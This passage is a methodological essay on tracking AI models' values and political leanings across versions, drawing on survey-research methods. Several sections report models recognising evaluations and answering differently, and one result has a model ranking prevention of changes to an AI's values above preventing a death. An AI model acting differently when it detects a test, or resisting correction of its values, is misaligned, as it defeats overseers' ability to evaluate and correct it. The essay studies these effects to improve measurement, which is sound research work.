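Even a successful test would not prove that two versions understand a question the same way. The article on notions of democracy makes this point about people and recommends cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask respondents what they took a question to mean. Researchers can ask a model the same thing in a separate session. Its explanation may not match what drives its answers. But if one version explains "freedom to publish" in terms of newspapers and the other in terms of fake images, the researcher knows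 which item to examine.

### When a newer model notices more

Tests of values increasingly use scenarios, and a more capable model may pick up details that its predecessor missed. Suppose a scenario puts an AI model in charge of a company's files, and a manager tells it to delete all emails older than a year. The scenario mentions earlier that a former employee's lawyer wrote to the company last week. An older version of the model deletes the emails in 80% of runs and a newer one in 35%. The newer version appears to give more weight to the law, but it may just have picked up the detail about the lawyer more often.

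To check, the researchers can add a sentence saying that the emails may be evidence in a lawsuit, then give both versions of the model the scenario with and without that sentence.

| | Original scenario | Legal risk spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 80% delete | 35% delete |
| Newer version | 35% delete | 35% delete |

In these invented results, the two versions behave alike once both have the relevant fact in plain view, so the 45-point difference came from how often each recognized the letter's importance. If the older version had still deleted the emails in 80% of runs, the versions would have differed in how they respond to legal risk. But the added sentence may itself influence both versions, because it signals that the researchers consider the risk important. A third scenario without the lawyer's letter would show whether the newer version has simply become more reluctant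 to delete anything.

The original result still matters to users, who will see fewer deletions, but it would be wrong to report it as a change in values. A more capable model may also recognise that a scenario is a test, and spelling out the details can't prevent that.

### When a newer model declines to answer

Refusals can make it impossible to tell whether agreement has risen or fallen. Suppose an older version always answers an item and agrees 70% of the time. After new training, its successor agrees in 45% of replies, disagrees in 15% and refuses in 40%. Leaving out the refusals gives 75% agreement, an apparent rise of five points. But if the successor had answered every time, its agreement could have been anywhere from 45% (if it had disagreed wherever it refused) to 85% (if it had agreed). The older version's 70% lies inside that range, so the data don't establish a change in either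 direction.

Researchers can narrow the range by instructing the model to choose an option, as long as they give every version the same instruction. Comparing only the questions that both versions answer avoids guessing but tends to remove the most contested questions. For example, an index of personal freedom that loses its questions on abortion and euthanasia may cover only books and speeches, which is narrower than its name suggests.

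*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times in Chinese and five times in English. It treated the rate of usable answers as a finding and analysed it together with the scores. For a trend series, this is better than discarding refusals, particularly if the series is meant to measure something like political neutrality, where declining to take a side may be the behaviour of interest.

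### When scores reach the end of the scale

The GSS had to replace its items on race because the answers became too lopsided. The same problem is likely to appear sooner in AI models, because a developer can train a model until it nearly always gives the preferred answer. Near the end of a scale, even a large change in the underlying value barely changes the percentage who agree. If agreement follows the same S-shaped curve as the formula for choices between outcomes, a one-unit rise in the underlying value lifts agreement from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%, or from 99% to 99.6%. A series could therefore show rapid change followed by a plateau while the underlying value rose at a constant rate.

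Two versions that both score 100% may also differ greatly in how much pressure it would take to change their answers. When scores bunch at the top, correlations between items shrink for the arithmetical reason Welzel's group described, so an invariance test may fail even if the items still work as before.

Ordered-category models reduce this problem but don't remove it for questions with only two options. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance isn't enough to compare averages on such items. One reason is that the amount of random error affects the percentage of answers that fall in each category. Suppose a model agrees whenever an internal score is above zero, and the score is normally distributed with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model will agree 84% of the time. If a newer version has the same average but a standard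 deviation of 2, it will agree only 69% of the time, although its underlying position hasn't changed.

The best protection is a set of items that range from easy to hard. Nearly every version of a model might tell a user that a business plan has a serious flaw. Fewer might do so if the user has already invested their savings, and fewer still if the user has asked only for encouragement. Researchers can then record how hard the items get before each version stops answering honestly. They should add harder items while the existing ones still separate the versions, and test stored snapshots on the new items too.

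## Respondents who have seen the questions before

A question can keep its meaning and still produce a false trend if respondents have seen it before. Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning for changes in answers caused by having been asked before. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which documents a long-running survey of Austrian voters, mentions familiarity with the question formats as a benefit, but lists less careful answers and more extreme attitudes as possible harms.

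*Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) gives five reasons to expect conditioning in the GSS. An interview may make people notice that others disapprove of one of their views or habits, so they change it or hide it next time. They may learn that having a job leads to many more questions, and say they don't have one so they can finish sooner. They may also understand the survey better, trust it more, or look up the answer to a factual question.

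### Separating conditioning from drop-out

People who agree to a second interview differ from those who drop out, so comparing them with newcomers doesn't isolate conditioning. The Austrian researchers related the quality of people's answers to the number of waves they had completed, up to 23. But someone who completes 23 waves was probably unusually willing to take part from the start.

Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, avoided this problem by comparing two overlapping GSS panels. One began in 2006 and the other in 2008, and the GSS interviewed each every two years. In 2008, the older panel was answering for the second time and the newer panel for the first. The researchers kept only those members of the newer panel who also took part in 2010, so everyone in the comparison had completed at least two interviews and both groups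 had shown the same willingness to return.

The 2013 dissertation reports an earlier version of this analysis in full. It compared 1,536 experienced respondents with 1,581 new ones on 297 items. At the 1% significance level, 21 items differed between the groups, while chance alone would produce about three. After a correction for the number of tests, 18 items still differed, and no more than about two of them should be false alarms.

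| Answer in 2008 | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their telephone | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 43.6% | 53.5% |
| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| Own standard of living is higher than parents' was | 59.5% | 66.2% |
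| Correct answer about antibiotics and viruses | 59.4% | 65.6% |

The antibiotics item is one of four science questions on which experienced respondents did better. None of the four differences was statistically significant after the correction, but all are consistent with people looking up the answers. The gap of about six points on hateful speeches is large by the standards of GSS trends. Experienced respondents were more tolerant on speech but stricter on premarital sex, so no single adjustment would remove such effects. Halpern-Manners also could not reliably predict which items would be affected, since many other sensitive questions showed no difference.

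He also checked 19 questions that were new to both groups in 2008. The groups' answers differed at the 5% level on only one, about what chance would produce, which suggests that the groups were comparable. In a separate experiment with an internet panel, conditioning tended to be strongest when interviews were close together and when questions were about past events that people found hard to recall on the spot.

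Pew Research Center (2021) found no large harmful effects from repeatedly interviewing its own panel. It suggests that being interviewed again may make people more honest, because they come to trust the researchers and stop exaggerating good behaviour such as voting. However, greater honesty can create a false trend. If 70% of a panel claim in their first interview to have voted, and only 65% do in their second because they exaggerate less, turnout will seem to have fallen even though it hasn't.

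Repeated cross-sections largely avoid the problem because each wave interviews new people. When a survey samples a few thousand people from a country of more than 200 million adults, almost no one takes part in more than one wave, so conditioning can't account for a difference between waves.

### Why a new model isn't a fresh respondent

A newly trained model has no memory of earlier test sessions, but its training data may include the survey questions and past answers to them. The GSS and WVS questionnaires are public, as are their results, a large literature about them, and many papers on how earlier models answered the same items. The amount of this material grows each year. A series on successive model versions may therefore resemble a panel whose members have been interviewed more times by each wave, and it lacks the newcomers who made the GSS comparison possible.

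Earlier exposure can affect a model's answers in three ways, which need different remedies. The model may have learned the item. It may know which answer people expect or approve of, even if the item is new. Or it may recognise that it is being tested and answer differently.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number, and asked for the item's text. On average, the replies were no closer to the real items (a similarity of 0.31) than a short definition of the trait would have been (0.32). GPT-5's replies were much closer, at 0.56.

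They also removed the most important word from each item and asked the models to fill it in. GPT-4o supplied the right word 40% of the time and GPT-5 79%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64%. Exposure can thus grow sharply between versions in one model family and hardly at all in another. Some of these words are easy to guess, though. On the values questionnaire, even models near the bottom of the ranking got about 41% right.

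Other results in the study are weaker evidence of exposure. The models nearly always identified which trait an item measured, and the best models could choose answers that produced a requested score. A person who had never seen the questionnaire could often do both just by understanding the statements. Han and colleagues also leave open how much exposure changes the answers models give for themselves, which researchers would need to know to track trends.

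**Knowing the expected answer**

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at once instead of one, its scores moved towards the socially admired end of each trait by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people.

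This probably happens because a model can tell what the questions are for when it sees several at once. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single item came from such a survey had about the same effect as giving it five items. Paraphrasing didn't reduce the shift, so memory of the exact wording can't explain it. Using only reversed items cut the shift by about half.

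These models are long out of date, but the differences between versions show how a false trend could arise. Asking ten items together instead of one moved Llama 2's score by 0.12 points and Llama 3's by 0.67. In a series that used batches of ten, Llama 3's personality could have seemed much more agreeable than Llama 2's merely because batching affected it more. Putting each item in its own session would have removed most of this effect in 2023, but a newer model may guess the purpose from a single item. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a similar pattern for values, in which models avoid claiming less admired values such as hedonism when researchers ask directly but show them in response to indirect prompts.

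### When the model recognises a test

People who answer the GSS have always known they are taking part in a survey. Any effect this has on their answers is present in every wave, so it largely cancels out of the trend. With AI models the effect may not cancel, because newer versions may be better at recognising tests.

Let r be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as a test, T the rate at which it endorses a statement when it does, and U the rate when it doesn't. Then

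observed endorsement = r × T + (1 − r) × U

Suppose two versions of a model both endorse a statement 90% of the time when they recognise a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If the older version recognises 40% of the prompts and the newer one 80%, the measured endorsement rate rises from 72% to 84%. The rise comes entirely from better recognition, and users would see no change.

The most systematic recent measurements come from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, a study published in September with co-authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models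 released between April 2025 and March 2026, the newest from each of three developers scored highest. The figure rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. (Anthropic's oldest model in the comparison was also its smallest, so size may explain part of its rise.)

These scores also depend on the questions used to measure them. Using the same set of questions for every model, instead of choosing the best set for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the whole rise for OpenAI. The scores also measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. Only ten of the 413 test transcripts came from a set of international opinion questions, so the study provides little evidence about value surveys in particular.

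*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separately measures how often a model recognises a test unprompted, by counting how often it mentions being tested in its reasoning or answer. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in its safety tests as in real traffic, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

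Recent models may recognise nearly all standard survey items as tests, because few users send a chatbot a bare statement with five lettered options. If r is already close to 1 in every version, it can't rise much further, so better recognition won't create a false trend. The series will then be consistent, but it will describe only how models answer when they recognise a test.

### What each remedy gives up

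No remedy deals with all three effects while keeping the comparability of fixed public wording.

| Remedy | Prevents learning the item? | Hides the expected answer? | Prevents test recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Yes, while they stay secret | No | No |
| Parallel forms, released one at a time | Yes, for the unreleased forms | No | No |
| Options matched for desirability | No | Partly | No |
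| Newly generated items | Mostly | No | Only if they resemble real use |
| Values inferred from real conversations | Yes | No, but the effect is part of real behaviour | Mostly |

Secret items also make it harder for a developer to deliberately train a model towards a value measure, which can make a series lose its meaning too. But outsiders can't check wording they can't see, and the GSS went years without noticing a missing word even in a public question. A research group could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and release the items later. If a model runs on its developer's servers, asking it a secret question also sends that question to the developer. A secret item has no human results to compare with unless a survey team asks people the same question.

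**Parallel forms** are sets of different items written to measure the same thing. A group can calibrate them on stored snapshots, publish one and keep the others secret. This has the same drawbacks as any splice, but it lets the group estimate the effect of exposure with the form-by-time test, by subtracting the change on a secret form from the change on the public one.

Suppose that between two versions of a model, agreement rises from 60% to 70% on the public form and from 61% to 64% on the secret one. The rise is seven points larger on the public form, which suggests that publication caused most of the apparent change there. The secret form serves the same purpose as the newcomers in the GSS study, although here the items are new rather than the respondents.

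A more direct way to discourage models from giving the expected answer just because it looks good is to match the options for desirability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does this with a personality questionnaire in which models choose between statements that look about equally admirable and say how strongly they prefer one. But the scores come from these choices, so researchers can't simply add them to a series of agree-or-disagree answers.

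**Newly generated items** go further, because the test changes along with the models. In July 2025, Jiang, Yi and colleagues presented a method called GETA in *Raising the Bar*. It borrows from adaptive testing in education, where a pupil who answers correctly gets a harder question next. GETA estimates how difficult each item is and how well a model conforms to a given value, then writes new items at a suitable difficulty. This is meant to address both leaked items and scores that have reached the top of the scale. Jiang and colleagues report that GETA's results matched models' behaviour on unseen items better than other methods' results did.

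The drawback is that two versions of a model no longer answer the same questions, so any comparison between them depends on estimates of how difficult the questions are. Suppose each version gives the preferred response to half of its questions, but the newer version's questions are estimated to be one unit harder. GETA would place the newer version one unit higher, but if its questions were in fact no harder, there was no rise. The approach also suits some values better than others. A question can be a harder or easier test of whether a model avoids biased remarks, but it is less clear what difficulty would mean for a question about whether abortion is justifiable, which has no agreed right answer.

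**Inferring values from real conversations** requires no test items. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then labelled the values expressed in each reply, which produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%.

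Because these were real users with real requests, the results describe what people actually received. But a change in the users or their requests can also change the results. Huang and colleagues found that the values Claude expressed depended heavily on the task and on the values of the person asking. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same one in about a fifth of cases. The task mattered too, and "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often in relationship advice. Suppose that value appears in 20% of relationship advice conversations and 1% of all others. If relationship advice grows from 5% to 10% of traffic, the overall figure rises from 1.95% to 2.9%, an increase of nearly half with no change in the model.

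A research group can correct for this by weighting each wave to the same mix of tasks, as survey researchers weight a sample to match the population. The correction fails if people start asking for different things within a task, which they may do because a new model is better at it. Researchers also can't use the method to assess a model before release, and outsiders rarely have access to the conversations. The labels come from a Claude model, which may be inclined to see helpfulness in Claude's replies. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked, but accepting a suggested label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

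Replaying old conversations would restore some of the lost comparability, because every version could answer the same realistic requests. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has another model write a new one. However, the earlier replies would still come from the old model, and Li and colleagues found that its style was still detectable even after they replaced the last nine messages. Using only the user's opening message avoids this, but leaves out anything that emerges later in a conversation.

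## What the published series of AI model values show

Several research groups have compared the values that successive AI models express in their answers. Most of these groups studied politics, and most of those found that newer models lean less to the left. They collected so many answers that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It is harder to tell whether the models' opinions changed or whether newer models express much the same opinions less strongly.

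### The Political Compass studies

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements. Respondents strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each one, and there is no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* that the test is popular but has no basis in political or psychological theory.

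In early 2025, Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu published the study that got the most press coverage. They gave the test to older and newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, they collected 3,000 responses from each model through three accounts, kept the default sampling settings, and prevented earlier answers from influencing later ones. Every version scored as libertarian left, but the newer versions scored further to the right than the older ones. GPT-3.5 moved significantly more than GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*.

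Three thousand responses leave little random variation, but they all answer the same 62 statements, so other political questions might give a different result. The researchers' explanations are also hard to test. *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) lists three: new training data, the number of interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot. GPT-3.5 had more users and also moved further, but with only two models, any other difference between them could explain this equally well. A fixed snapshot also doesn't learn from its conversations, so users could have influenced a newer version only through the data OpenAI chose to train it on.

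Weber and colleagues had made a smaller but better documented comparison. They gave the test 100 times each to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314.

| Average score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic axis | −6.59 | −5.40 | 18% smaller |
| Social axis | −6.07 | −4.73 | 22% smaller |

Both differences are highly statistically significant, but Weber and colleagues call GPT-4's lower bias negligible. Both can be true because, with 100 repetitions, even a small difference is statistically significant. The dates in the model names are only 13 days apart, so this compares two products that OpenAI offered at the same time and doesn't show a trend.

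The models also answered a personality questionnaire, and the order of the two tests affected the answers. A research group that reversed the order between waves could therefore have produced a shift by accident, as the General Social Survey did when it dropped five satisfaction items.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a series covering GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. It uses dated versions and several prompts, and tests how far the results depend on the role assigned to the model. The code, prompts and outputs are public. Across 4,000 generated answers, the newer models looked less left-leaning but still had the personality profile associated with progressive views in people. In the 2024 design, models completed two questionnaires 100 times in each of five roles, which would give 4,000 completed questionnaires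 for four models. If the 2026 study kept that design, each "answer" is a whole questionnaire, and only 400 of them record a model's politics when it has no assigned role.

### Different opinions or weaker ones

GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31% of the time on the Political Compass, and GPT-4 only 3% of the time. However, each model agreed, strongly or mildly, with 37% of the statements. GPT-4 could therefore have taken the same side as GPT-3.5 on nearly every statement and still scored closer to the centre.

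GPT-4's milder answers could explain the whole difference between its scores and those of GPT-3.5. Suppose a strong answer counts twice as much as a mild one, and that GPT-3.5 spread its strong answers evenly over the statements. Its average answer then had a strength of 1.31 (0.31 × 2 + 0.69 × 1), compared with 1.03 for GPT-4. That alone would bring the score 21% closer to the centre, which is about what happened on both axes. If a strong answer counts three times as much, the expected reduction is 35%, more than Weber and colleagues found. These estimates are rough, because the percentages of strong answers seem to include runs in which the models played assigned roles.

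The personality scores suggest the same thing. GPT-3.5 scored between 81% and 85% on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, while GPT-4 scored 75% on all three. If the five answer options are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, a respondent who always chooses the milder of the two answers that indicate a trait scores 75%. GPT-4 almost never used the strong options on this questionnaire, so it could hardly have scored above 75%.

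Users would notice milder answers, and a developer may have trained for them deliberately. But calling them a move to the right would be misleading, because the same change would make a right-wing model appear to have moved left. Researchers can distinguish milder answers from a real move to the right by scoring each answer only as agreement or disagreement. If the shift disappears, only the strength of the answers changed. They can also check the statements on which the old model took a right-wing position. Milder answers would move those scores to the left, whereas a real move to the right would not.

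### Weekly and daily readings

In the 2026 study *Changing Tunes*, researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and were based on real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right. The size of the drift varied by topic and model, and the drift often coincided with the release of a new version.

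Weekly testing is an advantage because two readings a year apart can't show whether a model changed gradually or in one step. With 36 readings, researchers can link a step to a release. A change between releases would suggest a new system prompt, a different search tool, or a problem with the scoring.

The models also hedged more over time. If a scorer places hedged replies near the centre, a model that started on the left will appear to move right, as it would on the Political Compass. Hedging alone can't move its score past the centre, though, so a model that moved from the left to clearly right of centre would have changed its position.

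The choice of topics is also a difficulty, because a rule proposed in the first week may be in force by the thirtieth. A model with access to recent news could then reasonably answer the same question differently. The GSS item on the "right to marry" had this problem after 2015. Asking about settled policies in the same format would help show how much of the drift came from events.

Daily readings show how much models' answers vary over short periods. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked several chatbots to rate the same actions and reforms in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. It measures drift as the average absolute difference between a model's ratings of the same item a given number of days apart. This average is above zero even if nothing else changes, because a model's answers vary at random.

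For Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus, ratings of presidential actions made 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Most of that difference appeared within one day, and it grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the following weeks. On a single day, these models' ratings mostly differed from those of other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points. A group that compared two days without checking for random variation would have reported several times the actual drift.

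Mistral's difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because its system changed once in the middle of the month. The other chatbots, which served as a control group, rated the same actions during the same weeks without a comparable jump, so political news is an unlikely cause. The researchers would need Mistral's older system to find out which part of the change mattered.

### Four open model lines over three generations

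Benchmarks with fixed right answers give an idea of how much models change in general. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all with published weights and at most 12 billion parameters. The five benchmarks covered common misconceptions, social bias, toxic language, stereotypes, and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered the same 200 questions per benchmark under three prompt templates, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

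The average score changed by 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. To see what chance would produce, Fan and colleagues simulated the results 5,000 times, assuming that accuracy stayed constant across the three generations. The average change in the simulations was 2.2 points. The comparison is rough because the simulation treats answers to the same questions as independent, but the observed change was 3.6 times the simulated one, which leaves a wide margin for error. Growth in model size doesn't explain all of the change either, because the average change was 7.7 points even when size stayed the same.

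The changes went in both directions, with 19 of the 40 scores falling. The average change in the published scores also differed greatly between model lines, at 3.7 points for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen. On the social bias benchmark, Qwen rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. Somebody who tested only the first and third generations would have found a rise of 2.3 points and concluded that almost nothing had changed.

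Nine of the 40 changes were ten points or more, close to the one-in-five rate assumed earlier for retrained models. But these are changes in averages over 200 questions, not in single value items, and some of the jumps may be measurement errors.

One template asked the models to reason before answering, but all replies were limited to 64 tokens, or about 50 words, and the script took the last option letter it found. A newer model that reasons at greater length could reach that limit before giving its answer. This might have contributed to Qwen's fall from 51.3% to 24.7% on the misconceptions benchmark. Fan and colleagues kept counts of correct answers for each template, so they could check whether the fall was concentrated in this one. They did not keep the individual answers, so nobody can regrade them.

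### From choices between outcomes to a utility scale

Political questionnaires measure positions on chosen topics, whereas *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's preferences fit together across many subjects. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program picked the pairs likely to be most informative. Each selected pair appeared in both orders, and the model could reply only "A" or "B".

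They then fitted what is known as a Thurstonian model. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some outcomes being harder to judge than others. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger variances bring the choice closer to 50–50 even if the average utilities stay the same.

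Mazeika and colleagues used three main measures of coherence:

- **Decisiveness** is how strongly a model favours one outcome over the other on average, with both orders combined.
- **Cycles** occur when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.
- **Predictive accuracy** is how often the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. A set of random choices would give about 50%.

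All three improved with model size. One possible reason is that small models more often pick an option because of its position, which makes their preferences look less coherent. In an online exchange about the paper, its first author argued that choosing by position is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick something. That is plausible when the outcomes are evenly matched, but less convincing when the model would clearly prefer one outcome if asked in another format, so studies should report the share of choices made by position for each model size.

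### The dispute over what the choices mean

The paper's most widely discussed results were exchange rates between human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve in which the utility of saving N people is a × ln(N) + b. Setting two such curves equal shows how many lives in one country the model treats as worth one life in another. If both have the same slope a, the rate is

N₁/N₂ = exp[(b₂ − b₁)/a]

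They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Because of the exponential, a small change in the difference between b₂ and b₁ has a large effect on these rates. With a slope of 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of 10 to 1, while a difference of 0.32 gives only 5 to 1. A change in the prompt can therefore halve an exchange rate while hardly affecting the correlation between the utilities from the two prompts. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations when they changed the language, punctuation, framing or option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These correlations are better evidence for the general ranking than for any particular exchange rate.

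A critic who reran some of the experiments objected to the question. The model reads two observations about the world and picks the implied state it would prefer, rather than choosing which of two people to save. News that somebody in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is clearly good, because malaria is common there, but the same news from the United States might also suggest an outbreak. So a model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less.

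The first author replied that comparing states of the world was intentional. He said the utilities barely changed when the team added the words "who would otherwise die" to rule out differences in health care. He accepted that the paper should have been clearer about whether the two outcomes were mutually exclusive. He also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

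This last point weakens the claim that the rates measure a fixed property of a model. It also means a switch to reasoning by default could create a false trend in the rates.

### Later tests of the same method

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with 50 outcomes and five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made their choices either without any setting or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. With ten repetitions in each order, each model made 122,500 choices.

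The broad ranking of outcomes stayed similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The largest differences concerned animals, human lives and the model's own survival. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three settings.

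For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This somewhat overstates the effect of the setting, because the highest of five uncertain estimates would exceed the lowest even if the setting had no effect. A separate experiment on preferences between countries used a better control. With Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, the rate expected by chance.

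Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences themselves shifted or the model was predicting what would suit a school essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting of the five models and Llama-3.1-8B the least, so two versions that agree in one setting may well disagree in another.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also replicated the basic finding in seven newer models. On average, fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then tested whether the utilities affected the models' work. They told a model that if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

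AI judges that didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of cases (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the model to do its best raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work. Offering to fund something harmful lowered it to 40.5%, so the models did not just ignore the offers. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. A rise in coherence between two versions would not show that the newer one pursues its preferences more actively, at least in writing tasks like these.

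### Larger models and later models

Mazeika and colleagues arranged their models by score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, not by release date. They found that among models from about the same time, the more capable ones had more coherent preferences. To show a trend over time, they would have to compare models of similar size from different years, or follow one developer's models from version to version.

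The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose these are the economic scores of four models, where a negative number means left:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −4 | −6 |
| 2026 | −3 | −5 |

Both model sizes moved one point to the right, but someone who tested the smaller model in 2025 and the larger one in 2026 would report a one-point move to the left.

*Large Means Left* (2025) found that models with more parameters had a stronger left-leaning political bias. If newer models are usually larger, their size would tend to hide a shift to the right, so it is a poor explanation for the rightward shifts in the Political Compass studies. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

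A difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models can be mistaken for a trend in the same way. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning it was more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save several. Their prompts named well-known dilemmas, asked for advice with questions such as "Should I pull the lever?" and listed the answers in a fixed order. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the comparison with prompts that described the scenario without naming it and didn't ask for advice. GPT-4o then gave the utilitarian answer 99–100% of the time, just like the reasoning models, so the original difference was in how the models responded to one prompt.

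It is practical to test each survey question in several wordings. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used 11 paraphrases of every Political Compass statement in 14 languages, though it tested seven models at a single point in time and did not produce a series.

### How the series compare

The table shows how each study scores on the survey practices described above. A question mark means that published summaries don't settle the point, and "not needed" means that every model answered the same questionnaire.

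| Study | Dated snapshots | Frozen instrument | Several wordings | Old and new instrument run together | Raw answers kept | Items not expected to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Panwang and Gu | ? | Items yes, settings ? | ? | Not needed | ? | ? |
| Weber and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | ? | No |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Yes | Items yes, settings ? | Yes | Not needed | Yes | ? |
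| *Changing Tunes* | ? | Items yes, scoring ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Only totals | No |
| Mazeika and colleagues (by capability, not date) | ? | Yes | For two models | Not needed | ? | No |

None of the published series clearly included items whose answers should have stayed the same, although these are easy to add. A few factual statements with the same four answer options would have shown whether GPT-4 avoided "strongly agree" even when a statement was obviously true.

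Developers could use system cards, the reports that describe how they tested a new model, to fill some of the gaps in the published series. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview showed that the model's choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered one model family and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. A card can reliably extend a trend if it reports results for the new model and its predecessor on the same version of a test. Developers can safely copy the older model's score from its own card only if nothing about the test has changed.

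Fan and colleagues give strong evidence that scores change substantially between generations, even if a few of the largest changes turn out to be errors. Their evidence doesn't show which values changed. Mistral's mid-month jump is also convincing, since its date is known and the other chatbots provide a comparison. The finding that models have a coherent broad ranking of outcomes, which is not a trend, has also held across new models, wordings and settings.

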